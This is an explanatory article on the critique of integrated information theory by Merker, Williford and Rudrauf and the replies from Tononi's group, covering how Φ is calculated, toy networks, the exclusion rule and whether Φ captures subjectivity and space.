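# The "mistaken identity" critique of integrated information theory

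## Integrated information theory and the 2021 challenge to it

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist and psychiatrist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed, largely at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its central claim is that an experience, such as seeing a blue sky, is identical to a particular pattern of causes and effects inside a physical system. The theory uses a number, Φ (phi), to measure how much consciousness is present.

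In May 2021, Bjorn Merker (an independent scholar in Sweden), Kenneth Williford (a philosopher at the University of Texas at Arlington) and David Rudrauf (University of Geneva) challenged that identity in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Their article, *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* (2021), argues that Φ measures how effectively information travels across a whole network of differentiated parts, and that Tononi has mistaken this for consciousness. Tononi, Boly and colleagues replied in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that the critics had misrepresented IIT's foundations, and that the theory's account of experience has nothing to do with information transfer.

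### From experience to physical requirements

Neuroscientists who study consciousness usually begin with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies a person's reports of experience. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) instead began with properties they think every experience has, which they call axioms. They then asked what a physical system would have to be like to account for these properties, and they call those physical requirements postulates.

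The current list of axioms comes from Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. It begins with a "zeroth" axiom, that experience exists, and adds five more. They illustrate these five with a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. "Substrate" here means the set of physical units, such as neurons, that according to IIT constitutes a conscious being.

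| Axiom | In the bedroom | Postulate: what the substrate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: experience exists for itself | The experience is there for the person waking, not for an onlooker | Have causes and effects within itself |
| Information: experience is specific | It is this experience, not a generic one | Be in a particular state that selects a particular cause and a particular effect |
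| Integration: experience is unitary | The left and right sides of the room appear in one view, not in two separate experiences | Do so as a whole, so that any cut into parts destroys some of its causal power |
| Exclusion: experience is definite | It takes in the scene in front, neither the left half alone nor the wall behind the head as well | Have a definite border: this set of units, no more and no fewer |
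| Composition: experience has structure | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Contain subsets of units with their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

A critic can accept every axiom and still reject the theory, because the postulates do not follow deductively from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation, and it rests on background assumptions, such as that a world exists outside experience. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues likewise held that nobody can doubt the axioms, but that the postulates are unproven assumptions about the physical world.

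Albantakis and colleagues also hold that the list is complete. They count a property as essential only if no one can conceive, without contradiction, of an experience that lacks it. On this test they exclude spatial extent, the flow of time, a sense of self and the division between subject and object, and they add that people actually have experiences without these properties in dreams, in meditation and on drugs. The critics put space and a subject's point of view at the centre of their own account. Completeness matters because, if no further property of experience is essential, then no further physical property is necessary, and any system that meets the postulates is conscious, whatever it is made of and however little it can do.

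The exclusion postulate has the most surprising consequences. Many overlapping sets of neurons in one brain could meet the other requirements to some degree, such as a large cortical network and the same network minus one cell. Under the exclusion rule, only the set with the highest Φ among these is conscious, and the others are not conscious at all, even dimly. Oizumi and colleagues defend the rule as a causal version of Occam's razor. They argue that without it, one would have to count a neuron's strong synapses as the cause of its firing, and also the strong synapses plus a few weak ones, and so on, eventually including stray cosmic rays hitting the membrane.

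According to the theory, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of the winning set. This structure consists of everything the set's units do to one another, individually and in combination, and how those causes and effects overlap. Its shape should account for how the experience feels, and Φ for how much experience there is.

### How the calculation works

The calculation of integrated information starts with a transition probability matrix, a table with a row for every state the system can be in and a column for every state it could enter next. Each cell holds the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state. To fill in the table, one sets the system to each state in turn and records what follows. The matrix therefore describes what the units would do in every state, including states that never arise.

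Take two units, A and B, each either on or off, and let each copy the other at every tick of a clock. If both are on, both will be on at the next tick, with probability 1. Now replace the connection from A to B with noise, so that B receives a coin flip in place of A's state. A still copies B and comes on for certain, but B comes on only half the time. The probability of the actual next state has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is

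log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

Cutting the connection from B to A costs the same. There is no way to separate the two units without losing something.

Suppose instead that A affects B but B does not affect A. Putting noise on the missing connection from B to A leaves the probability of the next state unchanged, so the ratio of the probabilities before and after is 1, and log₂ of 1 is 0. Because IIT scores a system by the cut that makes the least difference, Φ is 0 however strongly A affects B. Oizumi and colleagues compare this to a clerk who transcribes the recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects the clerk, but if the clerk has no way of affecting the board, he is not part of it.

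The full procedure adds several things to this sketch. In the preprint of the 4.0 paper, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) weight the loss by the probability of the state concerned:

φₑ = p · log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability that the intact system produces its effect state (in the copying pair, the next state), and p_cut is the same probability after the cut. The factor in front lowers the score of unreliable systems. In the perfect pair it equals 1 and has no effect, but if each unit copied correctly three times in four, the formula would give about 0.33 instead of 1 for the same cut. A matching formula for causes measures how far the cut lowers the probability that the system's selected cause would have produced its present state. The score for a cut is the smaller of the two results, because a system must have both causes and effects within itself.

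The search then covers every way of dividing the system, with each part losing its inputs, its outputs or both. To compare small cuts with large ones fairly, Albantakis and colleagues divide each loss by the greatest loss that a cut of that form could cause in any system of the same size, and take the cut with the lowest ratio. In the copying pair, a one-way cut causes a loss of 1 bit (the figure given above) out of a possible 1, and a two-way cut causes a loss of 2 out of a possible 2. The ratios are equal, and they break ties by taking the larger loss, so the pair as a whole scores 2.

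The next step is to score every subset of units, holding everything outside the subset fixed. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues work through, one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one unit of the pair on its own scores 0.06. The pair scores highest, so the exclusion rule leaves out the third unit. Three units have only seven subsets to check, but twenty have more than a million. In principle the search must also cover different grains of description, from molecules to brain regions and from microseconds to minutes, so nobody can carry it out for a real brain.

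Oizumi and colleagues compared three toy networks with different wiring. Five identical gates, each wired to all the others and to itself, had a low Φ because every gate did the same thing. Three tightly coupled pairs with links between them broke up into separate pairs, since each pair had a higher Φ than the whole. Five gates that each had a different set of three inputs had a high Φ. Oizumi and colleagues liken the last network to the cerebral cortex, and the one that broke up to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. The critics redescribe the last network's mixture of specialised parts and tight interconnection as network efficiency.

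In the theory, "information" means how far a mechanism's present state narrows down the system's own possible past and future, not a message that one unit sends to another. Oizumi and colleagues accept the consequence that a network whose units are all switched off can still be conscious, provided the units would respond if something switched them on. This definition is partly why Tononi and colleagues object to the phrase "information transfer".

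### The version under attack, and its photodiode

The critics addressed version 3.0 of the theory, which Oizumi and colleagues set out in 2014. Version 4.0 appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* in October 2023, well after the exchange had ended.

Versions 3.0 and 4.0 calculate Φ differently. In 3.0, Φ is the distance between the system's whole structure of causes and effects before the cut and the structure after it. This is measured by the "earth mover's distance", which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Version 4.0 replaced that measure with the formula above and split the old Φ into two quantities. The system score, φₛ, determines which set of units is conscious, while capital Φ adds up the values of all the components in that set's structure and gives the amount of consciousness. The axioms also changed. The 2014 list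 starts with existence and has no separate axiom of intrinsicality, although the idea of a system's own perspective appears throughout the paper.

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) nevertheless finds the same core idea in both versions, the difference between a full system and a partial one, and treats the new measure as perhaps the most notable change. An objection to that core idea therefore also applies to the current theory, though an objection to the details of the old distance measure may not.

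The 2014 paper gives an example of how simple a conscious system can be under the theory. Oizumi and colleagues describe a "photodiode" with two elements, a detector and a predictor. The detector receives two light inputs from outside and one input from the predictor, and turns on when at least two of the three are active. The predictor turns on when the detector has just been on, and its feedback makes the detector easier to trigger next time. When exactly one of the lights is on, each element copies the other's previous state, as in the earlier copying pair. The device's Φ in version 3.0 is 1 (a distance, not the 1 bit of the earlier example), and Oizumi and colleagues conclude that it is minimally conscious.

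In their view, the device does not experience light, because a temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have exactly the same experience. They describe its experience only as "it is like this rather than not like this".

Without the feedback, the detector merely drives an output and, according to the theory, is no longer conscious. The same is true of any network in which signals run only forwards, whatever its size. Oizumi and colleagues built such a network that reproduced the input–output behaviour of a looped network over at least four time steps. By their theory, the looped network is conscious but the forward-only one experiences nothing. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is conscious.

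Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue that such results disconfirm IIT, and that its proponents have chosen to embrace them. They add electrical power grids and social networks to the list of systems IIT would count as conscious, and see the theory drifting towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Tononi and colleagues reply that IIT does the reverse, since it predicts that only certain physical substrates can support consciousness. The photodiode example fits both descriptions, because IIT counts the photodiode as conscious but excludes a counterpart with only one-way connections.

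### The exchange in the journal

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes long target articles, each followed by short commentaries from other researchers and a final response from the authors. The target article went online on 19 May 2021. The lead commentary and the authors' response followed on 23 March 2022.

The critics questioned the construct validity of Φ, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. They examined its formal properties, its relation to key aspects of consciousness, and whether it varies with the right empirical circumstances. They also proposed another function for the cortical wiring that Tononi's group identifies with consciousness.

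Twenty-three commentaries appeared, four of them from IIT authors, including the lead commentary. Tononi signed that one with seven others, including Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. They complained that the target article had ignored so many essential publications that they had to set out the axioms and postulates themselves.

Some of the other nineteen contributions sided openly with the critics. One argued that anatomical and perceptual data are incompatible with IIT, and another called for an escape from "the IIT Munchausen method", named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Others addressed a single step in the argument, such as what exactly is wrong with panpsychism. Many were about consciousness in general, including why it evolved and whether it might reside in the brainstem.

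In their closing response, *The integrated information theory of consciousness: Unmasked and identified*, Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022) set apart two "outlier" positions, that the problem of consciousness has already been solved and that it is intractable. Commentators who rejected IIT still disagreed about what should replace it. One endorsed the critique wholeheartedly and held that the explanation of consciousness has been known for decades. Another found the critique persuasive but thought that no functional theory, including the critics' own, could explain why consciousness exists at all. The critics addressed the four commentaries by IIT authors last.

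## What Φ measures, and which systems it would make conscious

The critics' central argument has two premises:

1. Φ registers how comprehensively and how economically a network acts on itself.
2. Many networks that nobody has reason to think conscious do this well, among them power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks.

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf conclude that Φ measures network efficiency, and that Tononi was mistaken to identify it with consciousness. They could grant that a conscious brain needs a high Φ, but they deny that a high Φ is enough to make a system conscious.

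### "Information transfer"

Tononi and colleagues rejected the phrase "global information transfer", which the critics used in their target article, *The integrated information theory of consciousness*. They also objected that a conscious system must meet all five postulates, not just differentiation and integration.

Walker, Kim and Davies (2015), in *The Informational Architecture Of The Cell*, studied a model of nine proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. Each protein is either present or absent, and each activates or inhibits some of the others. The model reproduces, step by step, the sequence of protein states in a dividing cell.

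Walker and colleagues measured information transfer using transfer entropy, which is how much one protein's last state helps to predict another's next state, beyond what the second protein's own past reveals. They compared the yeast network with random networks that had the same number of proteins and links. The yeast network ranked at the top of this group in total transfer, and at the 95th percentile of a stricter group in which each protein kept its original number of links.

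The result for integrated information was different. Using a simpler measure than the 2014 version of Φ, Walker and colleagues found an average of 0.151 for the yeast network, compared with 0.099 and 0.170 for the two random groups. The differences were not statistically significant. A network can therefore transfer an unusual amount of information without integrating an unusual amount. If "information transfer" has its technical meaning, Tononi and colleagues are right.

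The critics answered in *The integrated information theory of consciousness: Unmasked and identified* that "transfer" was shorthand for causal change under perturbation. That is a fair description of the calculation, which begins with perturbations.

The critics answered the point about the five postulates by saying that their target is the computed maximum of Φ. The search for that maximum applies every postulate, so any system with a positive value has already met all five. The appeal to the five postulates therefore helps IIT only if some of the systems on the critics' list would fail one of them, most likely exclusion.

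### Testing the word "efficiency"

Network scientists already have a standard measure of efficiency. For a network of N units it is

E = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ 1/d

The sum runs over every ordered pair of units, and d is the number of steps on the shortest path from the first unit to the second. A pair with no such path adds 0.

In the one-way pair, A affects B but B does not affect A. The path from A to B has length 1 and there is no path back, so the pair's efficiency by the standard measure is E = ½ · (1 + 0) = ½, half the maximum for a pair. But its Φ is 0, so IIT does not count it as a single system.

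The two measures also disagree about well-connected networks. Any two units connected in both directions have an E of 1, because E depends only on the wiring. Φ also depends on the rule each unit follows and on the state the system is in. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) lists a published Φ of 1 for the photodiode, whose units copy each other, and of only 0.09 for an AND gate (on when all its inputs are on) coupled to an OR gate (on when at least one input is on).

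The critics use "efficiency" to mean comprehensive causal action of a network on itself, achieved with few elements, which is different from E. They cite pairs of circuits that perform the same function although one has a Φ of zero and the other does not. The looped and forward-only networks of Oizumi and colleagues are such a pair, and "efficiency" describes the difference between them well, because the forward-only network needed many more units to perform the same function.

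It fits the yeast network badly. Marshall, Kim and colleagues applied version 3.0 of the theory to the same model in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017). They left out one protein, which sends signals to the others but receives none, and found a Φ of 0.431 for the remaining eight in the final state of the cycle. They found a Φ of 0 for the "backbone", a version of the network that keeps only the connections needed to reproduce the sequence of cell division.

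The backbone does the same work with fewer connections, so it is the more efficient of the two in any ordinary sense. The extra connections in the full network make it robust, in that 378 of its 512 possible starting states lead to the state in which division is complete. The critics could reply that they count units, not connections, but both versions contain the same proteins, so the comparison would then be no evidence for or against their view.

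In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) make a related point with small networks that cycle through all their possible states. Such networks can all reach the maximum on measures of overall dynamics and information capacity, yet still differ in how much their subsets of units specify about one another. No score for how well a network performs as a whole captures that difference.

So "efficiency" is a poor name for Φ. Without that word, the first premise is that Φ measures how far a network acts on itself as a whole. Tononi would agree, since that is nearly his own definition. The disagreement is over whether consciousness requires anything more, so the argument depends on the second premise.

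### One Φ or many

Both sides write as if a network had one value of Φ. Hanson and Walker show that under version 3.0 it usually has many.

Ties in the calculation can give a system more than one value of Φ. For each mechanism (a unit or group of units), the procedure selects the set of units whose past states the mechanism constrains most irreducibly, and does the same for future states. Several sets often tie for the top score but have different probability distributions, and later steps use both the scores and the distributions. In a simplified calculation for one gate of the AND–OR pair, Hanson and Walker get 5/36 with one choice of tied sets and 5/72 with another. When they follow every permitted choice through the full calculation, they find 83 possible values of Φ for the pair. One of them is 0, so the theory does not settle whether the pair is conscious.

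Hanson and Walker repeated this for ten systems with published Φ values. Only the photodiode had a single Φ, and three of the ten could have either zero or a positive value. One of those was a group of three yeast proteins. Marshall and colleagues had reported a Φ of 0.09 for it, but Hanson and Walker found 244 values, from 0.00 to 0.83. The standard software returns one number because it picks the largest of the tied sets and, if several are equally large, the first on its list.

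Hanson and Walker also argue that ties must become more common as systems grow, which would make the problem worse for brains. Their argument fails because it counts too many candidate sets. For a system with n states, they compare n! candidate sets with at most n⁴ possible scores. But a system of on–off units with n states has only n − 1 sets of units to choose from, so no two of them have to share a score. Ties may still be common in large systems, but this argument does not prove it.

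A second, older doubt about uniqueness concerns the formula. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 measure the distance between probability distributions differently, and the two measures give different results for the same system. Hanson and Walker find it hard to imagine what fact about experience could justify either choice. Albantakis and colleagues present the measure in version 4.0 as the only one consistent with the postulates, which answers this doubt if one accepts how they turn the postulates into mathematics.

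The ties are also a problem for the critics, who can argue that IIT makes a network conscious only if its Φ is positive. For several small networks, version 3.0 gives no definite answer.

### Φ as a measure of agency

Some researchers use integrated information without applying it to consciousness. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) treats it as one ingredient of autonomous agency, and notes that this does not require accepting what IIT infers about consciousness. Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi, similarly conclude from their yeast result that the full network is causally autonomous, because it has a border that its own mechanisms maintain, but that the backbone is not.

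In their commentary on the target article, two philosophers of science thought the critics had exposed a fundamental problem, and went further by proposing that measures of integration are really measures of agency. In their account, something is an agent if a few goals explain how it matches many possible behaviours to many possible situations. An observer can establish this from outside, so nobody has to explain why the pattern should come with an inner feel. Seeing agency everywhere would also be less embarrassing than seeing consciousness everywhere, because calling something an agent means choosing a way to explain its behaviour, so a mistake would only produce a bad explanation.

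The same pairs of circuits are a problem for this proposal. If agency is a pattern in how behaviour depends on circumstances, two circuits with the same inputs and outputs have the same agency, yet one can have a Φ of zero and the other a positive Φ. Marshall and colleagues avoid this problem because their notion of autonomy concerns how a network produces its behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

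### From circuits to societies

Researchers have calculated Φ for small examples of two of the four kinds of system on the critics' list, circuits and gene-regulation networks. The yeast value below comes from Marshall and colleagues, and Hanson and Walker compiled the others.

| System | Units | Published Φ (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Photodiode | 2 | 1.00 |
| Digital counter with eight states | 3 | 1.72 |
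| Network regulating p53, a protein that suppresses tumours | 4 | 0.22 |
| Model of a virus and its host | 5 | 0.31 |
| Yeast cell-cycle network | 8 | 0.43 |
| Power grid | – | none |
| Society | – | none |

The yeast result is the most useful to the critics. Marshall and colleagues found that the eight proteins formed an integrated whole in every state of the cycle for which Φ is defined. In the final state, the whole also had a higher Φ than any smaller set within it, so the exclusion rule would select the whole. They drew no conclusion about consciousness. But according to IIT, a real system with this causal structure would have a very slight experience, provided no overlapping system had a higher Φ.

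The model does not establish whether a living yeast cell contains such a system, because it covers only a small part of the cell and omits, for example, the membrane. Adding the missing parts could shift the system's border or leave no such system at all.

Tononi's group uses the exclusion rule to rule out group minds. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair may have some integrated information. But the neurons within each brain affect one another far more than the two brains affect each other through speech, so each brain has a higher Φ than the pair. Since the pair overlaps with both brains, it is not conscious, and the same goes for a company or a nation. Strangely, the rule also implies that if surgeons connected two brains so densely that their joint Φ exceeded that of either one, the two people would stop having experiences of their own and a single new subject would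 replace them.

The group's case against consciousness in digital computers rests on how their physical parts act on one another, whatever program is running. A transistor in an ordinary chip acts directly on only a few others, and signals run mostly forwards, so the group expects the chip to break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. In its view, such a computer would experience nothing even if it simulated someone's brain in full detail and spoke just as that person would, though a machine with physical connections like those of a brain might be conscious.

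None of this shows that circuit boards in general lack consciousness under IIT. The photodiode is a circuit, and the digital counter has an even higher Φ. For a larger board, the answer also depends on what counts as a unit. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018) treats clusters of logic gates as single units and hides their internal workings. For one circuit, Φ was 0.453 at the level of individual gates, 0.080 when the units contained 2.75 gates on average, and 2.333 when they contained 11. Most ways of grouping the gates gave a Φ of 0. To show that a computer is not conscious, one therefore has to examine larger units as well as individual gates.

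The critics reply that nobody has computed Φ for these larger systems. When a person describes an experience, we cannot yet use the theory to tell whether the system speaking is the brain, part of it, or something larger that includes it. The argument about two people in conversation is plausible, but it depends on an estimate of which Φ would be higher.

In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report that the computation needed to calculate Φ grows in proportion to n · 53ⁿ for n on–off units, so each added unit multiplies it more than fiftyfold. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units, unless one makes special assumptions about the system.

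Nilsen and colleagues also tested substitutes for Φ that take less computation, using random networks of three to six units. The better ones had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the highest Φ that a network could reach, and they were good at identifying networks with a low Φ but not those with a high one. Nobody knows whether that pattern holds for large systems. If it does, a substitute might show that a power grid has a low Φ but could not show that it has a high one.

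This lack of calculations also weakens the critics' second premise. Generators on a grid influence one another in both directions, so the grid probably has a positive Φ. But the exclusion rule also requires the grid to score higher than every chip, relay and generator within it, and nobody has shown that it does. The critics have therefore established what IIT implies for small circuits and have a good case for gene-regulation networks, but they have not established what it implies for grids or societies.

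### Do these cases refute the theory?

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue that such systems disconfirm the theory. But Tononi's group already accepts that a photodiode can be conscious, so a conscious counter does not contradict anything it believes. Refuting the theory with the counter would require evidence that the counter has no experience. The critics, like nearly everyone, are convinced that it has none, but they have no measurement to show this. The counter cannot report anything, and no agreed test works without reports or behaviour.

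That conviction is still some evidence, because every theory of consciousness starts from unproven judgements, such as that people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep. IIT's supporters rely on such judgements when they cite the cerebellum as a part of the brain that contributes nothing to consciousness. If they trust these judgements about brains but not about circuits, their justification has to be that the theory does very well where it can be checked.

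The label "panpsychist" fits IIT only in part. Koch, who signed the lead commentary, subtitled his 2019 book *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*, but under IIT crowds are not conscious and, its supporters expect, neither are ordinary computers. Applying the label also doesn't refute the theory, because a critic still has to show that simple systems have no experience, or that IIT provides no good reason to think they do.

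The second of these is more promising for the critics. Biologists can use Φ to study how a cell regulates itself without mentioning experience, so a positive Φ does not by itself give anyone a reason to infer consciousness. But Φ and consciousness could still be the same thing, just as a liquid that a chemist describes only as H₂O is still water. To show that Tononi has identified the wrong thing, the critics need a case in which Φ and consciousness do not match in a being whose consciousness can be checked by other means, and people are the clearest examples of such beings.

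## Whether Φ captures the features of experience

Tononi's group bases IIT on properties that people can supposedly confirm in their own experience, but Merker, Williford and Rudrauf think the theory matches experience badly. In their view, Φ has little to do with what an experience means to the person having it, and it leaves out the subject and the subject's point of view.

### From axiom to postulate

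To get from the axioms to the postulates, Albantakis and colleagues define physical existence by what people can observe and manipulate, so existing physically means having causes and effects. They then restate each axiom in terms of causes and effects.

This last step assumes that whatever is true of every experience is also true, in causal form, of its substrate. Explanations do not usually work this way. For example, the molecules that explain why water is wet are not themselves wet. Tononi's group can reply that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, and that identical things share all their properties. But this reply uses the identity to support the postulates, so the postulates cannot also be a reason to believe in the identity.

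The philosopher Tim Bayne, in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), asked what kind of reasoning is meant to lead from IIT's axioms to its postulates. It could be a deduction, as when theorems are derived from Euclid's axioms, or an inference to the best explanation, as when we conclude from wet streets that it rained last night. The second reading is more plausible, but it requires a comparison with other explanations, and Bayne found none in the literature on IIT. Albantakis and colleagues have since adopted the second reading, so they still need to provide that comparison.

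Bayne also argued that none of the axioms is both self-evident and strong enough to constrain a theory. If the axiom of composition means only that ordinary human experience has parts, it rules out no theory of consciousness, because proponents of every theory accept that. If it means that every possible experience has parts, it is no longer self-evident, since a newborn or a very simple creature might have an experience without any.

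Niccolò Negro, a philosopher who wrote one of the commentaries, thought that the critics had misread the axioms of intrinsicality and information. But he also thought their complaint pointed to a real problem, which he restated as one of uniqueness. IIT does not specify how a postulate follows from its axiom, so a different postulate might fit the same axiom equally well.

Exclusion is the clearest case. Suppose that a network of neurons has a Φ of 5, that the same network without a few of its cells has a Φ of 4, and that both are conscious. The larger network might experience a whole room and the smaller one the room without one corner. Each experience would be definite, with certain contents and no others, so both would satisfy the exclusion axiom. The exclusion rule nevertheless allows only the larger network to be conscious. It limits how many experiences can share the same neurons, which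 does not follow from an axiom about the contents of a single experience.

Other rules would fit the axiom too. Every set with a positive Φ could have its own definite experience, or only the largest such set could be conscious. A person could not tell by introspection which rule is correct, because a second experience in some of the same neurons would not be part of their own, so they would never notice it.

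The exclusion rule also makes a creature's consciousness depend on its surroundings. A bacterium with a small positive Φ would be conscious on its own, lose consciousness when it joined a microbiome (a community of microbes) with a higher Φ, and regain it when it left. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience exists for itself. A defender could say that the bacterium stops being a separate entity once it joins the larger system. But that reply assumes the exclusion rule, so it cannot help justify the rule.

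Oizumi and colleagues had defended the exclusion rule as a causal form of Occam's razor. In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues appeal to a principle of maximal existence, according to which the one that exists among competing candidates is the one that exists the most, as measured by integrated information. The exclusion rule follows from this principle, but the principle is a general claim about what exists. Nobody can confirm it by examining their own experience, which was supposed to be the source of IIT's special certainty.

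*System Integrated Information* (2022) describes a measure that uniquely satisfies the postulates of existence, intrinsicality and information. This narrows the choice of formula for someone who accepts those postulates, but Negro's problem concerns the earlier step of accepting them.

In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), who are members of Tononi's group, make a broader case for the theory. They argue that there must be a reason why space feels extended and time feels as if it flows, and that a science limited to what people can do and report will not find it. They want a good overall explanation that draws on introspection and reason as well as brain evidence. This standard is sensible, but a theory with a different exclusion rule could try to meet it too.

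*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) is more pessimistic, arguing that anyone who accepts Φ as the correct translation of the axioms must also use the theory to interpret every experiment, so no result could refute it. That conclusion is too strong if researchers treat people's reports as independent evidence. Even so, the translation remains an assumption in recent work. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, published in March 2026 and based on version 3.0, still describes IIT as starting from axioms and inferring postulates from them.

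### What makes an experience informative

The critics accuse IIT of confusing what an experience means to its subject with the number of states a system could be in. Tononi's earlier writing leaves the theory open to this charge. In a 2008 passage that Bayne quotes, Tononi compares a person looking at a blank screen with a photodiode. When the screen lights up, the photodiode distinguishes between two possibilities, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The person also rules out a red screen, a green screen and every frame of every film, and Tononi says these alternatives add to what "light" means for the person.

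Taken literally, this is implausible. Bayne points out that people with achromatopsia, who can no longer experience colour, can still experience brightness. They can see that a screen is light even though they can't see red. One could reply that a different range of alternatives is necessary, but one would then have to say which range and why.

The wording of the axiom has changed since then. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues wrote that an experience "is what it is by how it differs from alternative experiences". *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) says only that experience is specific: "it is *this one*". The new axiom is harder to deny but gives less support to a postulate about alternatives. Bayne remarked of the older version that every toaster is also the particular way it is.

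Larissa Albantakis, the 4.0 paper's lead author, replied to the critics in a commentary that Φ concerns a system's actual state. She is right that Φ is not a count of possible states, since a system's Φ can change from one state to the next while the number of possible states stays the same. But the calculation still uses the other states, because it measures how much the actual state narrows them down.

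Albantakis also addressed the worry that nothing in IIT's toy networks could be informed by its past, since each unit responds only to its present inputs and keeps no record of earlier ones. She replied that networks of memoryless units can have memory. In the copying pair from the earlier example, if A is on and B is off, they swap states at every tick. The pair preserves a trace of how it started, although neither unit does. This answers the worry about memory, but a network can preserve a trace that means nothing to it.

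The neuroscientist Romain Brette asked in his commentary whether the present moment can depend on moments that nobody experiences. He gave the example of a photodiode in a sealed box, where the changes it could detect never happen.

The two-element photodiode of 2014 illustrates the puzzle. Suppose that, inside the box, one of its two lights stays on and the other stays off, and that the detector and predictor both start off. Each element then copies the other, so both stay off. The device never enters three of its four possible states, but its Φ is still 1 because the calculation covers what the elements would do in those states. If the first light also goes off, the detector can no longer respond to the predictor, because it needs two active inputs and can receive at most one. Φ then falls to 0. According to IIT, a minimal experience has ended, even though both elements were off before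 and are still off.

It is normal for causal powers to depend on unrealised possibilities. A smoke alarm that has never sounded still protects a house, because it would sound if there were smoke. But it is contentious whether an experience can depend on such facts when everything that actually happens stays the same.

IIT's supporters accept that experience can change while brain activity stays the same. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, distinguish an inactive neuron, which is silent but could fire, from an inactivated one, which could not. They predict that if someone disabled the sideways connections within certain visual areas, the experience of space would cease, even if signals kept travelling forwards through those areas. In principle, an experiment could test this prediction and so address Brette's question. But if the intervention left all of a person's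 brain activity unchanged, they would still say that they saw space as before. A report could reveal the loss only if the intervention also changed some activity, and then the change in activity might explain the report.

### A subject and a point of view

A system meets the intrinsicality postulate if it acts on itself, but the critics deny that this makes it a subject of experience. A thermostat acts on itself through the room, because it switches on the heating and the warmth then switches it off, but hardly anyone would conclude that it feels cold.

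The thermostat example has the same weakness as the power grid counterexample, since people who accept a conscious photodiode may also accept a conscious thermostat. It is more useful for exposing an ambiguity in the term "intrinsic perspective." In the calculation, the term means that only causes and effects within the system count. Excluding an outside observer does not mean that the system contains a subject.

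The critics think that a subject needs a point of view, and they describe it with projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective. In its simplest form, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z from the eye appears in a picture at

x = f · X / Z

where f sets the scale of the picture. Two rails 1.5 metres apart are separated by 0.3f in the picture at a depth of 5 metres, but only by 0.03f at 50 metres. The gap shrinks towards zero with distance, which is why the rails seem to meet at the horizon. At Z = 0 the formula has no value, because it would mean dividing by zero. The eye's own position therefore appears nowhere in the picture, although it determines how everything in the picture is arranged. The critics think of the point of view in this way, as the origin from which experienced space is projected and not as one of the places within it. Their full account uses three-dimensional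 projective space, so that objects keep their depth.

Williford and Rudrauf have a stake in this argument, because they fault IIT for lacking a point of view, which is the central feature of their own theory of consciousness. The critics' closing response, *The integrated information theory of consciousness: Unmasked and identified*, cites their work with Daniel Bennequin, including a 2017 mathematical model of embodied consciousness and a 2020 paper that uses the model to explain why the moon looks larger near the horizon. The objection may still be right, but their stake in it is a reason to ask how well IIT can explain space on its own terms.

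### Space from a grid of units

Haun and Tononi made the most detailed attempt to do this. They began by reflecting on what it is like to see an empty canvas or a night sky. They argue that such a scene consists of countless overlapping "spots" and feels extended because of how these spots relate to one another. Any spot overlaps some others, and in each such pair the shared part is also a spot (connection) and the two together make a larger spot (fusion). Spots also contain smaller spots or lie within larger ones (inclusion).

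They then looked for the same relations in a row of eight on–off units, A to H, each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours. With all the units off, they tested each of the 255 possible groups of units and found 133 "distinctions", groups whose causes and effects could not be reduced to those of their parts. CDE and DEF are both distinctions, and so are their overlap, DE, and their union, CDEF. Of the 133, 117 had the pattern of relations that Haun and Tononi associate with extended space. The exceptions were distinctions with causes and effects on single units, which they compare to points.

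For comparison, they scrambled the connections and made some of them negative. The scrambled network had more distinctions, 153, but none of them fitted the pattern. This result shows that the wiring matters and that having many distinctions is not enough to produce the pattern. They also used the pattern to define other features of space. The size of a spot, for instance, depends on how many smaller spots it contains.

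The result concerns the shape of the cause–effect structure, not the number Φ, which Haun and Tononi did not calculate. It also depends on whether experience contains so many spots. In experiments, people can usually report only a few items from a crowded display. Ellia and colleagues consider someone who sees thirty dots scattered on a screen and cannot remember where they all were. They think the person more likely saw every dot in its place and forgot most of the positions than had only a vague impression of "dotness". But experiencing every overlapping region of an empty canvas would involve far more than seeing thirty dots in their places. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that people can check their proposal only coarsely through introspection.

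Haun and Tononi use the grid to explain how space could feel extended, but they say that they have not dealt with depth or with the feeling that space is centred on the perceiver. Both features are central to the critics' account. Haun and Tononi suggest that the feeling of a centre might come from links between visual areas and the areas that map the body, but they did not model this.

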